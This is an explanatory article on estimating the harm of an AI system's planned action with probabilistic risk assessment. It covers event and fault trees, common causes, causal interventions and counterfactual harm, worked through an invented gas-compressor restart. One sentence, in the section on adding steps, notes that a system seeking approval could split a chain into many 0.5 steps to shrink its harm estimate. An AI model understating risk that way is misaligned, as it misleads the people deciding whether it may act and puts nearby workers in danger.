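# Estimating the Harm an AI System's Planned Action Could Cause: Chained Probabilities, Costs and Unknown Risks

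## What a statement of risk contains

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating, in numbers, the harm that a technical system or an action could cause. Engineers developed it for reactors, rockets and chemical plants. The same methods apply to an AI system that is about to take an action with consequences, such as opening a valve, deleting a database or sending a payment. A statement of risk sets out in writing what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The AI system or a separate checker can prepare the statement, and whoever has authority over the action can use it to decide whether the action goes ahead.

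### Scenario, likelihood, consequence

The standard form of the answer comes from two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated the question as three questions and each answer as a triplet (s, p, x). Here s is a scenario, one specific course of events from a starting event to an outcome; p is the probability of that scenario; and x is its consequence, the damage done. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

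R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example in which the scenario is a fire and explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the consequences are 100,000 dollars of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. The consequences can be a list because the definition doesn't require injuries and dollars to be converted into one unit. Kaplan also labels the scenario in which everything goes as planned s₀, and advises analysts to begin by describing it very clearly. For an AI system about to act, s₀ is the plan, and analysts need it to measure how far another scenario departs from what was intended.

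Neither a statement of uncertainty nor a list of hazards, meaning sources of danger, meets this definition on its own. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, an heir who does not yet know whether an estate will bring one million dollars or two faces no loss, and so no risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. An operator who knows only that a tank contains ammonia therefore knows very little about the risk. The operator also needs to know how the ammonia could get out, how probable that is, and who would be nearby.

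The set also has to be complete. Kaplan marked this with a small c after the closing bracket, meaning that the set should include all the possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones. A missing scenario adds nothing to the total, as if its probability were zero, so omissions always lower the estimated risk. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the Fukushima accident, the operator of the Fukushima plants in Japan had estimated that damage to a reactor core would occur about once in a million reactor-years at full power. Its assessments covered only events that began inside the plant, which left out earthquakes and tsunamis. They also considered the reactors one at a time and assumed that a reactor without electricity could draw it from its neighbour, which three of the reactors could not do after the tsunami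 of March 2011. Kaplan and Garrick proposed an extra category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, but how to put a believable number on it remains unsolved.

### Probability, as frequency and as belief

The middle term of the triplet, probability, is used for two different things. One is frequency, the share of trials in which something happens, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin, which anyone can measure by tossing the coin. The other is degree of belief, a number for how confident someone should be given the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick kept the word "probability" for degree of belief and used frequency to set its scale. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has of drawing a number no higher than 632, without looking, from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow therefore has an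 exact meaning, even though the race will be run only once.

Most proposed actions resemble the horse race. A particular valve will open once, in particular weather and with a particular crew on shift, and no table of past trials matches those conditions exactly. The probability can then only be a degree of belief, which people may dismiss as somebody's opinion. Kaplan and Garrick replied that two rational observers with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities. That may be right as an ideal, but real estimators fall well short of it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an introduction to the method from Stanford's Hoover Institution, warns that some experts do not know what they do not know, and that some shade their estimates toward the decision they want. Degrees of belief can be trusted to the extent that earlier ones matched what later happened, and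 a later section explains how to check this.

Evidence enters a probability through conditions. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B once A has happened. A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6. If someone peeks and reports that the number is even, only two, four and six remain, so P(six | even) is 1/3. The rule that joins two events is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

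and Paté-Cornell calls it essential to every computation of a scenario's chances. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, applies it to floods: the probability of high water, times the probability that the dike breaks given high water, times the probability of deaths given both. With invented figures of 1 in 100 a year, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, the product is 1 in 4,000 a year. The second figure has to be the chance of a break *during high water*. A dike's failure rate on an ordinary day would be far lower and would make the whole product look harmless.

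### Expected loss, and what it hides

With a probability and a cost for each scenario, the obvious next step is to multiply and add. The result is the expected loss:

expected loss = p₁ × x₁ + p₂ × x₂ + … + p_N × x_N

Expected loss is the average loss per trial over a very long run of trials. Many engineers treat it as the definition of risk. The Delft textbook uses it as its primary definition, while acknowledging that the triplets are more general.

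An action that is certain to cost 100 dollars has an expected loss of 100 dollars, and so does an action that has a one-in-a-million chance of costing 100 million dollars and otherwise costs nothing. A business can budget for the first. The second will almost certainly never cost anything, but if the loss occurs, it may end the business. This difference remains over any ordinary number of repetitions. Done a thousand times, the first action costs exactly 100,000 dollars, while the second has about a 99.9% chance of costing nothing and about a 0.1% chance of costing at least 100 million dollars.

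This is why Kaplan and Garrick found "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". They proposed describing a risk with a curve that gives, for every size of loss, the probability of a loss at least that large. For the first action, the curve is at 1 up to 100 dollars and then drops to zero. For the second, it is at one in a million up to 100 million dollars. The curves cross, so neither risk is simply the bigger one, and the equal averages don't show this.

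A single number is still useful. An insurer with many millions of independent exposures like the second one comes close to paying the average, and anyone making a decision has to rank the options somehow. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst can reduce each option to one figure by weighting each loss by how much it matters to the person deciding, but they warned that this discards a great deal of information. How heavily to weight the extremes is also a matter of preference. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that when the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer drew a limit curve for reactor accidents in 1967, he made it stricter for large accidents because he believed that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones. Paté-Cornell would keep such preferences out of the estimate and bring them in only at the decision. That is a reason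 to report the triplets themselves, since readers can compute the expected loss from them but can't recover them from the expected loss.

### Chance and ignorance

A probability like the "one in a million" in the second action is usually not known. Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is well balanced, each face has a probability of 1/6, and the only uncertainty is which face will come up. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation and remains even when the probabilities are known. If the die may be loaded and nobody knows how, the probabilities are uncertain too. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

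An invented example shows why a statement of risk should keep the two separate. Suppose the doubtful die is equally likely to be a kind that never shows a six or a kind that shows one a third of the time. The probability of a six on the next throw is half of zero plus half of 1/3, which is 1/6, the same as for the balanced die. A statement that gives only "1/6" therefore doesn't distinguish the two dice, although their probabilities differ over repeated throws. The probability of two sixes in a row is 1/36 for the balanced die and 1/18 for the doubtful one.

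| | Balanced die | Doubtful die |
|---|---|---|
| Six on the first throw | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Sixes on both of the first two throws | 1/36 | 1/18 |
| Six on the next throw, after one six | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Six on the next throw, after ten throws without a six | 1/6 | about 1/176 |

If a six stands for an accident, the table has two implications for repeated actions. First, two accidents in a row are twice as likely with the doubtful die as squaring the single-throw probability would suggest, because whatever made the first one likely is still there for the second. Second, an inspection or a trial run can be worth doing when the uncertainty is epistemic, since ten throws nearly remove the uncertainty about the doubtful die but add no information about the balanced one.

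Epistemic uncertainty also depends on whose knowledge is used. Kaplan and Garrick cite a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, he would have said that reaching in for his mail wasn't risky, which was a reasonable answer given what he knew. A statement of risk therefore needs to include the evidence behind it, since an AI system that lacks one fact known to other people can reason correctly and still choose a dangerous action. To express this uncertainty numerically, Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single probability p in each triplet with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies.

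### Where the method came from

Engineers developed these tools for machines too dangerous to learn about by trial and error. Wellock writes that Bell Labs devised the fault tree in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program. A fault tree is a diagram that works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that produce it. The nuclear industry adopted the technique, and the US Atomic Energy Commission's 1975 reactor study became the first full probabilistic risk assessment. According to NASA's overview of the method (2018), the agency tried it in the 1960s, mostly on the Apollo program, but believed the estimated risk to be too high and abandoned quantitative assessment until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger. For the chemical industry, *Canvey Island Study*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), records an early assessment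 of a British processing complex in 1978.

### From a standing plant to a proposed action

Most of these assessments describe an existing installation that will keep running, and they express risk as a rate, such as core-damage events per reactor-year. The risk of a proposed action is more naturally expressed per act. A larger difference is that an action has alternatives, including doing nothing.

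Doing nothing also carries risks. Kaplan and Garrick made this point in reply to critics who argued that nobody should build reactors because no list of reactor accidents could be complete. They agreed that the list would be incomplete, but answered that whatever people did instead would need a risk analysis with the same gap. Incompleteness alone therefore cannot favour one option over another. The gap need not be the same size for every option, however, which matters for novel actions. Decades of experience with leaving a machine switched off may justify a shorter list of unknowns for that option than for a procedure no one has tried. The options should still be compared with each other. On Kaplan and Garrick's account, no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person accepts a risk only as part of the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk, and would refuse even a small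 risk if the same benefit were available with less. *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) builds this comparison into its procedure, which identifies the alternatives first, then analyses the risks of each, and only then selects one.

American nuclear regulation has a close precedent for judging an act before it happens. Maintenance makes a plant more reliable, but it may also mean taking a safety pump out of service while the reactor runs. In 1999 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to "assess and manage the increase in risk" before any such work. The NRC's guide to the rule, *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, explains that this was partly because an earlier version of the rule had only recommended the assessment, and inspectors found that plants had sometimes skipped it, in some cases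 when the work significantly increased risk. The word "increase" makes the plant without the maintenance work the baseline. The guide also states that a favourable assessment cannot justify work that breaks another regulation.

An estimate of this kind is useful only if it is ready before the action. By Wellock's account, the 1975 reactor study employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars, and no one can commission such a study for every pump. Nuclear operators instead keep a model of the plant and run it for the configuration they are about to create, as the Electric Power Research Institute's *CRM Tutorial* (2026) describes. An AI system that works in one well-mapped plant could do the same. A general-purpose system facing an unfamiliar task has no such model and must think of the scenarios on the spot, when it is most likely to miss some.

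Early estimates can change a plan as well as permit or forbid it. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes how analysts assessed an incinerator for chemical munitions at Tooele while it was still being built. They found that the main danger to workers was that vapour from the chemical agent could collect in an airlock that fed the furnace, and ignite. The project added a vent to the airlock and limited how long any item could stay in it. Apostolakis also insists that independent experts review such results before anyone uses them in a decision. An AI system that has to act within seconds cannot wait for experts to do this, so any independent review has to come from a checker built and tested in advance.

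## Chains of cause and effect, from leak to injury

Suppose an AI system runs part of a gas plant and plans to restart a compressor without purging it. Purging means flushing the machine with an inert gas, such as nitrogen, so that leftover fuel gas and air cannot mix. Purging takes time, and the plant earns nothing from the compressor while it is stopped. The compressor sits in an enclosure with a ventilation fan. Without the purge, gas may escape into the enclosure and form a flammable mixture with the air, something may ignite the mixture, and a worker may be nearby when it ignites. The plant is invented, and all its figures are illustrative.

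### Forward from the mixture: the event tree

An event tree is a diagram that runs forward from an initiating event, the first departure from normal, through branches to outcomes. Here the initiating event is the flammable mixture. The control system starts with these figures:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A flammable mixture forms | 0.02 |
| It ignites, given a mixture | 0.1 |
| It explodes, given ignition (otherwise it burns as a fire) | 0.3 |
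| A worker is nearby | 0.2 |
| Serious injury, given an explosion with the worker nearby | 0.5 |
| Death, given an explosion with the worker nearby | 0.1 |

The remaining probabilities come from multiplying along the branches. The probability that a mixture forms and ignites is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Three tenths of these ignitions are explosions (0.0006) and seven tenths are fires (0.0014). The probability of an explosion with the worker nearby is 0.0006 × 0.2 = 0.00012. Half of those cases end in serious injury (0.00006) and a tenth in death (0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000). In the rest, the harm to the worker is less severe.

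In the remaining two outcomes, either no mixture forms (0.98) or one forms and disperses without igniting (0.018). Together with the fire and the explosion, the four probabilities add up to exactly 1, which is a quick check that no branch is missing from the calculation.

A real tree could grow very large, since every yes-or-no event doubles the number of paths. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft guide for the American offshore oil industry, keep trees small by drawing a branch only where an event's result changes the outcome. In their worked example, three safety systems and a crew may each help stop an accident. If the first system works, the accident is over, so that path has no branches for the rest. Four yes-or-no events could make sixteen paths, but the finished tree has five. The compressor tree likewise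 has no branch for the worker's location if nothing ignites.

Some branch points have more than two branches. A blowout preventer is the stack of valves that seals an oil well in an emergency. When it has to close, there may be drill pipe, steel casing or nothing across it, and its cutting blades perform differently in each case. Cross and Youngblood give each condition its own branch, with probabilities that add to 1.

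### Backward from the mixture: the fault tree

The first figure, 0.02, is an input to the event tree. Nobody has restarted this compressor unpurged enough times to measure it directly, so analysts usually get it from a fault tree, which they extend backward from the mixture until they reach parts with known failure rates. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991) divides the work in the same way, with an event tree to lay out the sequence and a fault tree to model each event in it.

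Gates connect the causes. Under an AND gate, all the events below have to happen for the event above to happen. Under an OR gate, one is enough. The compressor's mixture can form in two ways. In one, the ventilation has a fault (0.01) AND ordinary seepage from the unpurged machine builds up to a flammable level in the still air (0.8, given the fault). In the other, the ventilation works (0.99) AND gas escapes faster than the fan can clear it (0.0121, given working ventilation). An OR gate joins the two:

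P(mixture) = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.0121 = 0.008 + 0.012 = 0.02

Adding the probabilities is correct here because the ventilation cannot be both faulty and working. When two causes can occur together, the analyst has to subtract the overlap. For two independent causes with a probability of 0.1 each, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19.

Analysts extract the minimal cut sets from the finished tree. These are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the unwanted event. Cross and Youngblood's simplest case is a drilling-mud pump with three minimal cut sets: the pump does not start, it stops running, or it loses power. Each set contains a single failure, so the pump has no backup. The compressor has one single-failure cut set, because a large enough gas leak forms a mixture even if the fan is working.

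The wording of the unwanted event determines which failures an analyst counts. Cross and Youngblood reject "System A fails" as too vague, and illustrate this with the emergency disconnect on a floating drilling rig. The disconnect frees the rig from the well and triggers the device that seals the well. An analyst estimating the probability of an oil release should count only failures to trigger the sealing device. An AI system that writes "the restart goes wrong" at the top of its tree is being equally vague, because the phrase covers both a tripped motor and a cloud of gas.

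### Published figures for ignition

Engineers can look up probabilities for the middle of the chain. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (Uijt de Haag and Ale, 2005), a Dutch government manual that engineers call the Purple Book, tabulates the probability that a leak from fixed equipment ignites immediately. For a gas of low reactivity, such as methane, the probability is 0.02 for a leak below 10 kilograms per second and 0.09 for one above 100. For more reactive gases, such as propane, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7. The compressor's 0.1 lies between the two figures for small leaks.

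A cloud that does not ignite at once may still do so later, depending on what it meets and how long it stays there. The manual uses the formula

P(t) = P_present × (1 − e^(−ωt))

where P_present is the probability that an ignition source is there when the cloud passes, t is the time the cloud spends around it, and ω measures how effective the source is. For one minute of contact, a motor vehicle ignites the cloud with probability 0.4, an indoor boiler with 0.23, and each person in a populated area with 0.01. Three minutes around the same vehicle give 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. Uijt de Haag and Ale caution that these numbers are not well established and should serve only as a guideline.

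Ignition probability remains uncertain in newer models. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (Lager, 2026), written for Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection, splits this probability into two factors: the probability that the gas reaches an ignition source, and the probability that the source then ignites the gas. Some models supply only the second factor, so users need their own model for the first. Offshore Norge, the industry association that publishes one of these models, says the quality of the user's model is critical to the result. The models also disagree. For a large hydrogen leak, such as one of 15 kilograms per second, one model Lager reviews gives an ignition probability of 0.35, and the model Lager recommends gives 1.

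Some published figures are planning conventions rather than estimates. For land-use planning, Lager sets the probability of ignition outside a plant's boundary to 1, because otherwise the plant's safety zones would depend on how many houses and roads happened to be nearby. This is sensible for planners, but an AI system would be misusing the figure if it copied it into a best estimate of what one restart will do.

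The split between explosion and fire has even weaker support. Uijt de Haag and Ale give 0.4 for an explosion and 0.6 for a flash fire when a cloud ignites in the open. They note in their commentary that another Dutch study had used 0.7 and 0.3, and that they chose between the two arbitrarily. Using 0.4 instead of 0.3 in the compressor tree would raise the probability of an explosion from 0.0006 to 0.0008, and using 0.7 would raise it to 0.0014. The probability of death would rise in the same proportion. Neither open-air figure really fits an enclosure, because an enclosure confines the gas.

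### From heat and pressure to injury

The last steps of the chain need a link between a physical exposure and what it does to a person. The usual tool is a probit equation. It converts the exposure into a number, Pr, and a bell-curve table converts Pr into a probability: a Pr of 2.67 means 1%, 3.72 means 10%, and 5 means 50%. For death from heat on bare skin, Uijt de Haag and Ale give

Pr = −36.38 + 2.56 × ln(Q^(4/3) × t)

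where Q is the heat in watts per square metre and t is the time in seconds. At 10,000 watts per square metre, roughly ten times full sunlight, 20 seconds of exposure give a Pr of 2.7, or about a 1% chance of death. After 49 seconds the chance is 50%. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast the worker can get away.

Blast is harder. HSE's *Explosion Consequence Assessment*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes direct injuries, such as a ruptured eardrum, from indirect ones caused by flying debris. Even for the eardrum, published figures differ. Skob, in a conference poster on protective walls, uses

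Pr = −15.6 + 1.93 × ln(ΔP)

where ΔP is the peak pressure of the blast above atmospheric pressure, in pascals. The 50% point comes out at about 43 kilopascals (kPa), a little under half of normal atmospheric pressure. *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, an American military handbook, puts it between 13 and 19 pounds per square inch, which is 90 to 131 kPa.

Deaths are more uncertain again. Skob's equation for lethal damage is

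Pr = 5 − 0.26 × ln[(17,500/ΔP)^8.4 + (290/I)^9.3]

where I is the impulse, the pressure added up over the duration of the blast. For a long blast the second term almost vanishes, and the equation gives 50% deaths at 17.5 kPa. At that pressure Skob's own eardrum equation gives only about 4% ruptured eardrums, and the military handbook puts the beginning of lung damage at 10 pounds per square inch, about 69 kPa. A blast that kills half the people it reaches while sparing nearly all their eardrums can't be killing them by pressure alone. The lethal equation makes sense only if most of the deaths come from collapsing walls and debris, so it may be quite wrong for a worker in the open.

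Lager similarly concludes that a general equation for blast deaths is extremely difficult to establish, because indirect effects kill at far lower pressures than those that collapse a lung, and they depend on walls and loose objects that differ from site to site. The Norwegian guidelines instead use a single threshold of 40 kPa, at which a collapsing building is expected to kill half the people in it. The software manual of DNV, a risk-assessment company, lists at least six methods for the same step.

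Accident records offer a rough check. HSE lists ten explosions above 20 kPa on North Sea installations between 1973 and 1997. All ten caused significant damage, and five of them injured or killed people. The compressor tree's combined probability of serious injury or death is 0.6, which is roughly consistent with that record. But the North Sea figure covers harm to anyone on board, while the tree's covers harm to one worker standing close by, and ten explosions are far too few to establish a reliable probability.

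### One fault behind several steps

In the tree so far, the worker's location is independent of the explosion. The 0.2 is an average over all restarts, and standard sources give similar averages. For example, Uijt de Haag and Ale's manual gives 0.2 as the fraction of the population present at night in an industrial area with a night shift. These averages don't account for why someone is there.

Suppose the ventilation fault from the fault tree affects more than the mixture. In still air, the gas stays longer around hot surfaces and switches, so it is more likely to ignite. By the manual's formula, the probability of ignition rises from 0.0333 to 0.2 if the mixture stays around the same source six or seven times as long. The fault also sets off an alarm, and a technician comes to check the fan.

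| | Ventilation fault (0.01) | No fault (0.99) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture forms | 0.8 | 0.0121 | 0.02 |
| Ignition, given a mixture | 0.2 | 0.0333 | 0.1 |
| Worker nearby | 0.9 | 0.193 | 0.2 |

The right-hand column is identical to the figures in the first tree. An auditor who checked each of them against plant records would find no mistake. But the probability of an explosion with the worker nearby is now

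0.01 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.000432 with the fault

0.99 × 0.0121 × 0.0333 × 0.3 × 0.193 = 0.000023 without it

The sum is 0.000455, compared with 0.00012 in the first tree. The probability of death rises from 0.000012 to 0.0000455, and the probability of serious injury rises from 0.00006 to 0.000228. Both are nearly four times as high as before.

The only wrong factor is the 0.2 probability that a worker is nearby, which was not conditioned on an explosion. The probability of an explosion is still 0.0006, because the tree used conditional probabilities up to that point (ignition *given a mixture*, explosion *given ignition*). The calculation should use the probability that a worker is nearby *given an explosion*, which is 0.000455 / 0.0006, or 0.76. This is much higher than 0.2 because four in five explosions happen during a ventilation fault, when somebody is almost always there.

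Engineers call such a fault a common cause because it makes several steps of a chain more likely at once. This one is present in only 1% of restarts but accounts for 95% of the explosions with a worker nearby. Because so much of the risk comes from one fault, it is useful for the control system to check the fan before it does anything else. If the ventilation works, the probability of death is about 0.0000023, a twentieth of the corrected figure.

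A Bayesian network keeps track of connections like these. It is a diagram in which every event is a node, and arrows run to each node from the events that directly affect it. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of those events. With V for the ventilation fault, M for the mixture, I for ignition, E for the explosion and W for the worker nearby, the probability that all five occur is

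P(V, M, I, E, W) = P(V) × P(M | V) × P(I | M, V) × P(E | I) × P(W | V)

Event trees and fault trees can both be converted into a network. The branches of an event tree become entries in the tables of successive nodes. A gate of a fault tree becomes a table that contains only ones and zeros. For an AND gate, the output has probability 1 if every input has happened and 0 otherwise. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If a detector confirms a mixture in the enclosure, the probability of a ventilation fault rises from 0.01 to 0.4, and after an explosion it is 0.8. The drawback is that someone has to supply every probability in the tables, and a node with three yes-or-no causes already needs eight.

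### How reactor assessments treat common causes

Reactor analysts met this problem early because reactors depend on backups. A second pump protects against the failure of the first only if the two don't fail together. When analysts know the shared cause, they model it directly. For offshore systems, Cross and Youngblood use the same name for a shared support system, such as a generator, in every fault tree that depends on it. In the calculation, its failure then disables all the dependent equipment at once.

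Other shared causes are harder to list, such as a design flaw in both pumps or a mechanic who makes the same error twice. For these, analysts use the beta-factor model. Let each of two identical pumps fail when called on with probability Q, and let β be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause that disables both. Then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Squaring 0.01 would give 0.0001, which is about eleven times too low. If the shared cause would also disable a third identical pump, adding one hardly helps, because the 0.001 from the shared cause remains. The same reasoning applies to a plant that has three copies of one AI model check each other's risk estimates.

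β is hard to estimate. In *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) point out that records of shared failures are sparse and open to interpretation, and that new reactor designs may have none. They studied a pair of emergency diesel generators, for which industry data put the share of failure events that disable both at 0.0138. For one mechanism, a cracking coupling in the oil system, they simulated forty years of metal fatigue and maintenance and found a share of only 0.0023. The coupling accounted for just one of 52 recorded failures, so the combined estimate fell only slightly, to 0.0136. The chance of an imperfect repair contributed far more to the uncertainty in the simulated figure than the physics of the crack did, which suggests that two machines may fail together because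 the same people maintain them.

The beta-factor model suits identical backups, but the ventilation fault affects three different things (a gas mixture, an ignition source and a technician). No single fraction describes those effects, so the fault needs its own node.

### Watching restarts and causing one

A control system could underestimate the danger of restarting the compressor unpurged if it counts past accidents in the plant's logs instead of working through the chain of events. Suppose operators have restarted it unpurged a thousand times without an accident. They chose when to restart, and if they did so only when the gas reading was low, the log has no record of unpurged restarts at higher readings.

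The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing an action from taking it. P(harm | restart) is the probability of harm among observed restarts. A system deciding whether to act needs P(harm | do(restart)), the probability of harm if the system makes a restart happen, whatever the operators would have chosen.

Suppose the gas reading is high before one restart in ten. An unpurged restart produces a flammable mixture with probability 0.155 at a high reading and 0.005 at a low one. The average is 0.1 × 0.155 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.02, the figure in the tree. Flammable mixtures formed in only 0.005 of the restarts in the cautious operators' log. A system that used this rate and restarted at any reading would underestimate the average probability by a factor of four, and the probability on a high-reading day by a factor of 31.

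In Pearl's method, do(restart) means deleting the arrows that run into the restart node, here the one from the gas reading to the operators' decision, and leaving the rest of the network as it was. The gas still behaves as before, but the reading no longer determines whether a restart happens. The log can then sometimes supply the answer, through a weighted average over the readings:

P(harm | do(restart)) = sum over readings of P(harm | restart, reading) × P(reading)

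This works only if the reading captures everything that influenced both the operators' choice and the harm. If an operator waited because they smelled gas, the log doesn't record the smell. The formula also needs some restarts at every reading, and the cautious operators never restarted at a high one. A longer log of the same kind would still lack those restarts, so the figure for high readings has to come from a physical model or a fault tree.

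Selection can also make a precaution look harmful. If operators purge only when they suspect a leak, accidents may be more common after purged restarts than after unpurged ones. A system that learned only from these records would then conclude that purging causes accidents.

A system should condition on everything it has observed and treat only its own act as an intervention. A worker standing near the compressor, for example, is evidence that something may be wrong with the fan. Given that evidence, the probability of an explosion is 0.000455 / 0.2, or about 0.0023, nearly four times the average of 0.0006. If the system had sent the worker there for an unrelated job, the probability would stay at 0.0006, since sending someone to a compressor doesn't break its ventilation.

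### Leaving out branches, and adding steps

Even when every probability in a tree is properly conditional, the tree can mislead by leaving out a branch. The compressor tree counts injuries only from explosions, although a fire is more than twice as likely. If a fire killed a nearby worker one time in twenty, it would add 0.0014 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000014 to the probability of death in the first tree, more than the 0.000012 from explosions. Checking that the outcomes add up to 1 doesn't catch this omission, because the tree already includes the fire and lacks only a branch for the injuries it could cause. An analyst has to trace every end point that isn't plainly harmless through to any injury, property damage or financial cost.

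The opposite error is to keep adding steps until the product is tiny. Someone could split the fatal explosion into a chain of ten events and give each a probability of 0.5 because it "might or might not" happen, which makes the product about 0.001. But later steps are often very likely once the early ones have happened, and if the true conditional probabilities were 0.9, the product would be about 0.35. The error is hard to see because no single 0.5 looks unreasonable. A system that benefits from approval could also easily use this method to lower its own estimate of the harm.

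Splitting a step correctly does not change the chain's overall probability. For example, an ignition probability of 0.1 can be split into a 0.5 chance that gas reaches a hot surface and a 0.2 chance that the surface then ignites it, and the product is still 0.1. If a more detailed chain gives a much smaller answer than the coarse one, the analyst should be able to name the new evidence that lowered it. If there is none, the detailed probabilities were probably estimated without assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

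Another test is whether the harm could still happen without a given step. A system might add "the worker ignores the alarm" to the compressor's chain with a probability of 0.1, which would reduce the first tree's probability of death from 0.000012 to 0.0000012. But a worker can also die because the alarm never sounded, or because it sounded only a second before the explosion. The system has to include those cases as separate branches and add their probabilities to the total.

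## What counts as harm and what it costs

The chain from leak to injury gives a probability for each outcome of the restart. To state the risk, an analyst also needs the cost of each outcome, but must first decide which bad outcomes to count against the action. For example, a patient who dies after a treatment may have died of the treatment or of the disease.

### Harm as a comparison

On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into a measure that an AI system could compute. They pick a default action for the comparison, such as giving no treatment, and use a causal model to work out what that action would have done for the same person in the same circumstances. The harm is then

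harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U, the utility, is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. Because of the maximum, a case in which the action helped counts as zero harm. To estimate harm before acting, the system averages this quantity over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

The test case is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate. If the default is to leave patients untreated, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. It also saves 40% of patients, compared with 30% for treatment 1, so both treatments have a net gain of 30 percentage points.

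Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected gain over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, although doctors prefer the first. The system can represent that preference by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures its aversion to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and treatment 1 still scores 0.8. Whether λ should be above zero is disputed. A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer either treatment.

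A clinical trial also cannot measure the 10%, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Based on the survival rates alone (80% with treatment 2, 50% without), the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The 10% figure assumes that the treatment is as likely to kill a patient who would have recovered without it as one who would not.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as normal for the situation. They had introduced it in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which defined harm as a yes-or-no matter. An action does harm if the outcome falls below the default and the action caused that outcome in place of a better one:

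harm = max(0, min(default utility, U(better outcome)) − U(actual))

They consider every alternative action and use the largest result. If the default is being cured, treatment 1 now harms 16% of patients, because 20% die under it and treatment 2 would have cured four in five of those. Treatment 2 harms all 20% who die under it because it caused their deaths, even though half of them would otherwise have died of the disease.

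| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 20% | 20% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

The disagreement about treatment 1 is entirely about the baseline, since Richens and colleagues' formula also gives 16% if treatment 2 is the default action. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and would seem to do better than one who gives treatment 2. That follows only if the doctor minimises harm and ignores benefit. Under the λ rule, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 scores higher if λ is below 3.

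The rival definition has its own awkward case. An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, so no rescue could have succeeded. Richens and colleagues point out that the officer still counts as having harmed the soldier, because the definition's test for causation allows an analyst to hold the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed.

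### Where the baseline changes the verdict

Whether Alice harms Bob by not giving him golf clubs he would have enjoyed depends on the default. If she is a friend who owes him nothing, the natural default is that she keeps the clubs, so she has merely failed to benefit him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with the default utility. For example, a waiter who customarily gets 20 dollars on a 100-dollar bill is not harmed by a tip of 20, even if the diner had 30 in her wallet.

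Changing the baseline can also reverse which of two actions counts as less harmful. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery restores full health, a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient, say 0.01. If the baseline is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.01. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the baseline is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.005. A doctor who only minimises harm would then refuse to operate however small p was, which seems too cautious for a patient who might gladly take the risk.

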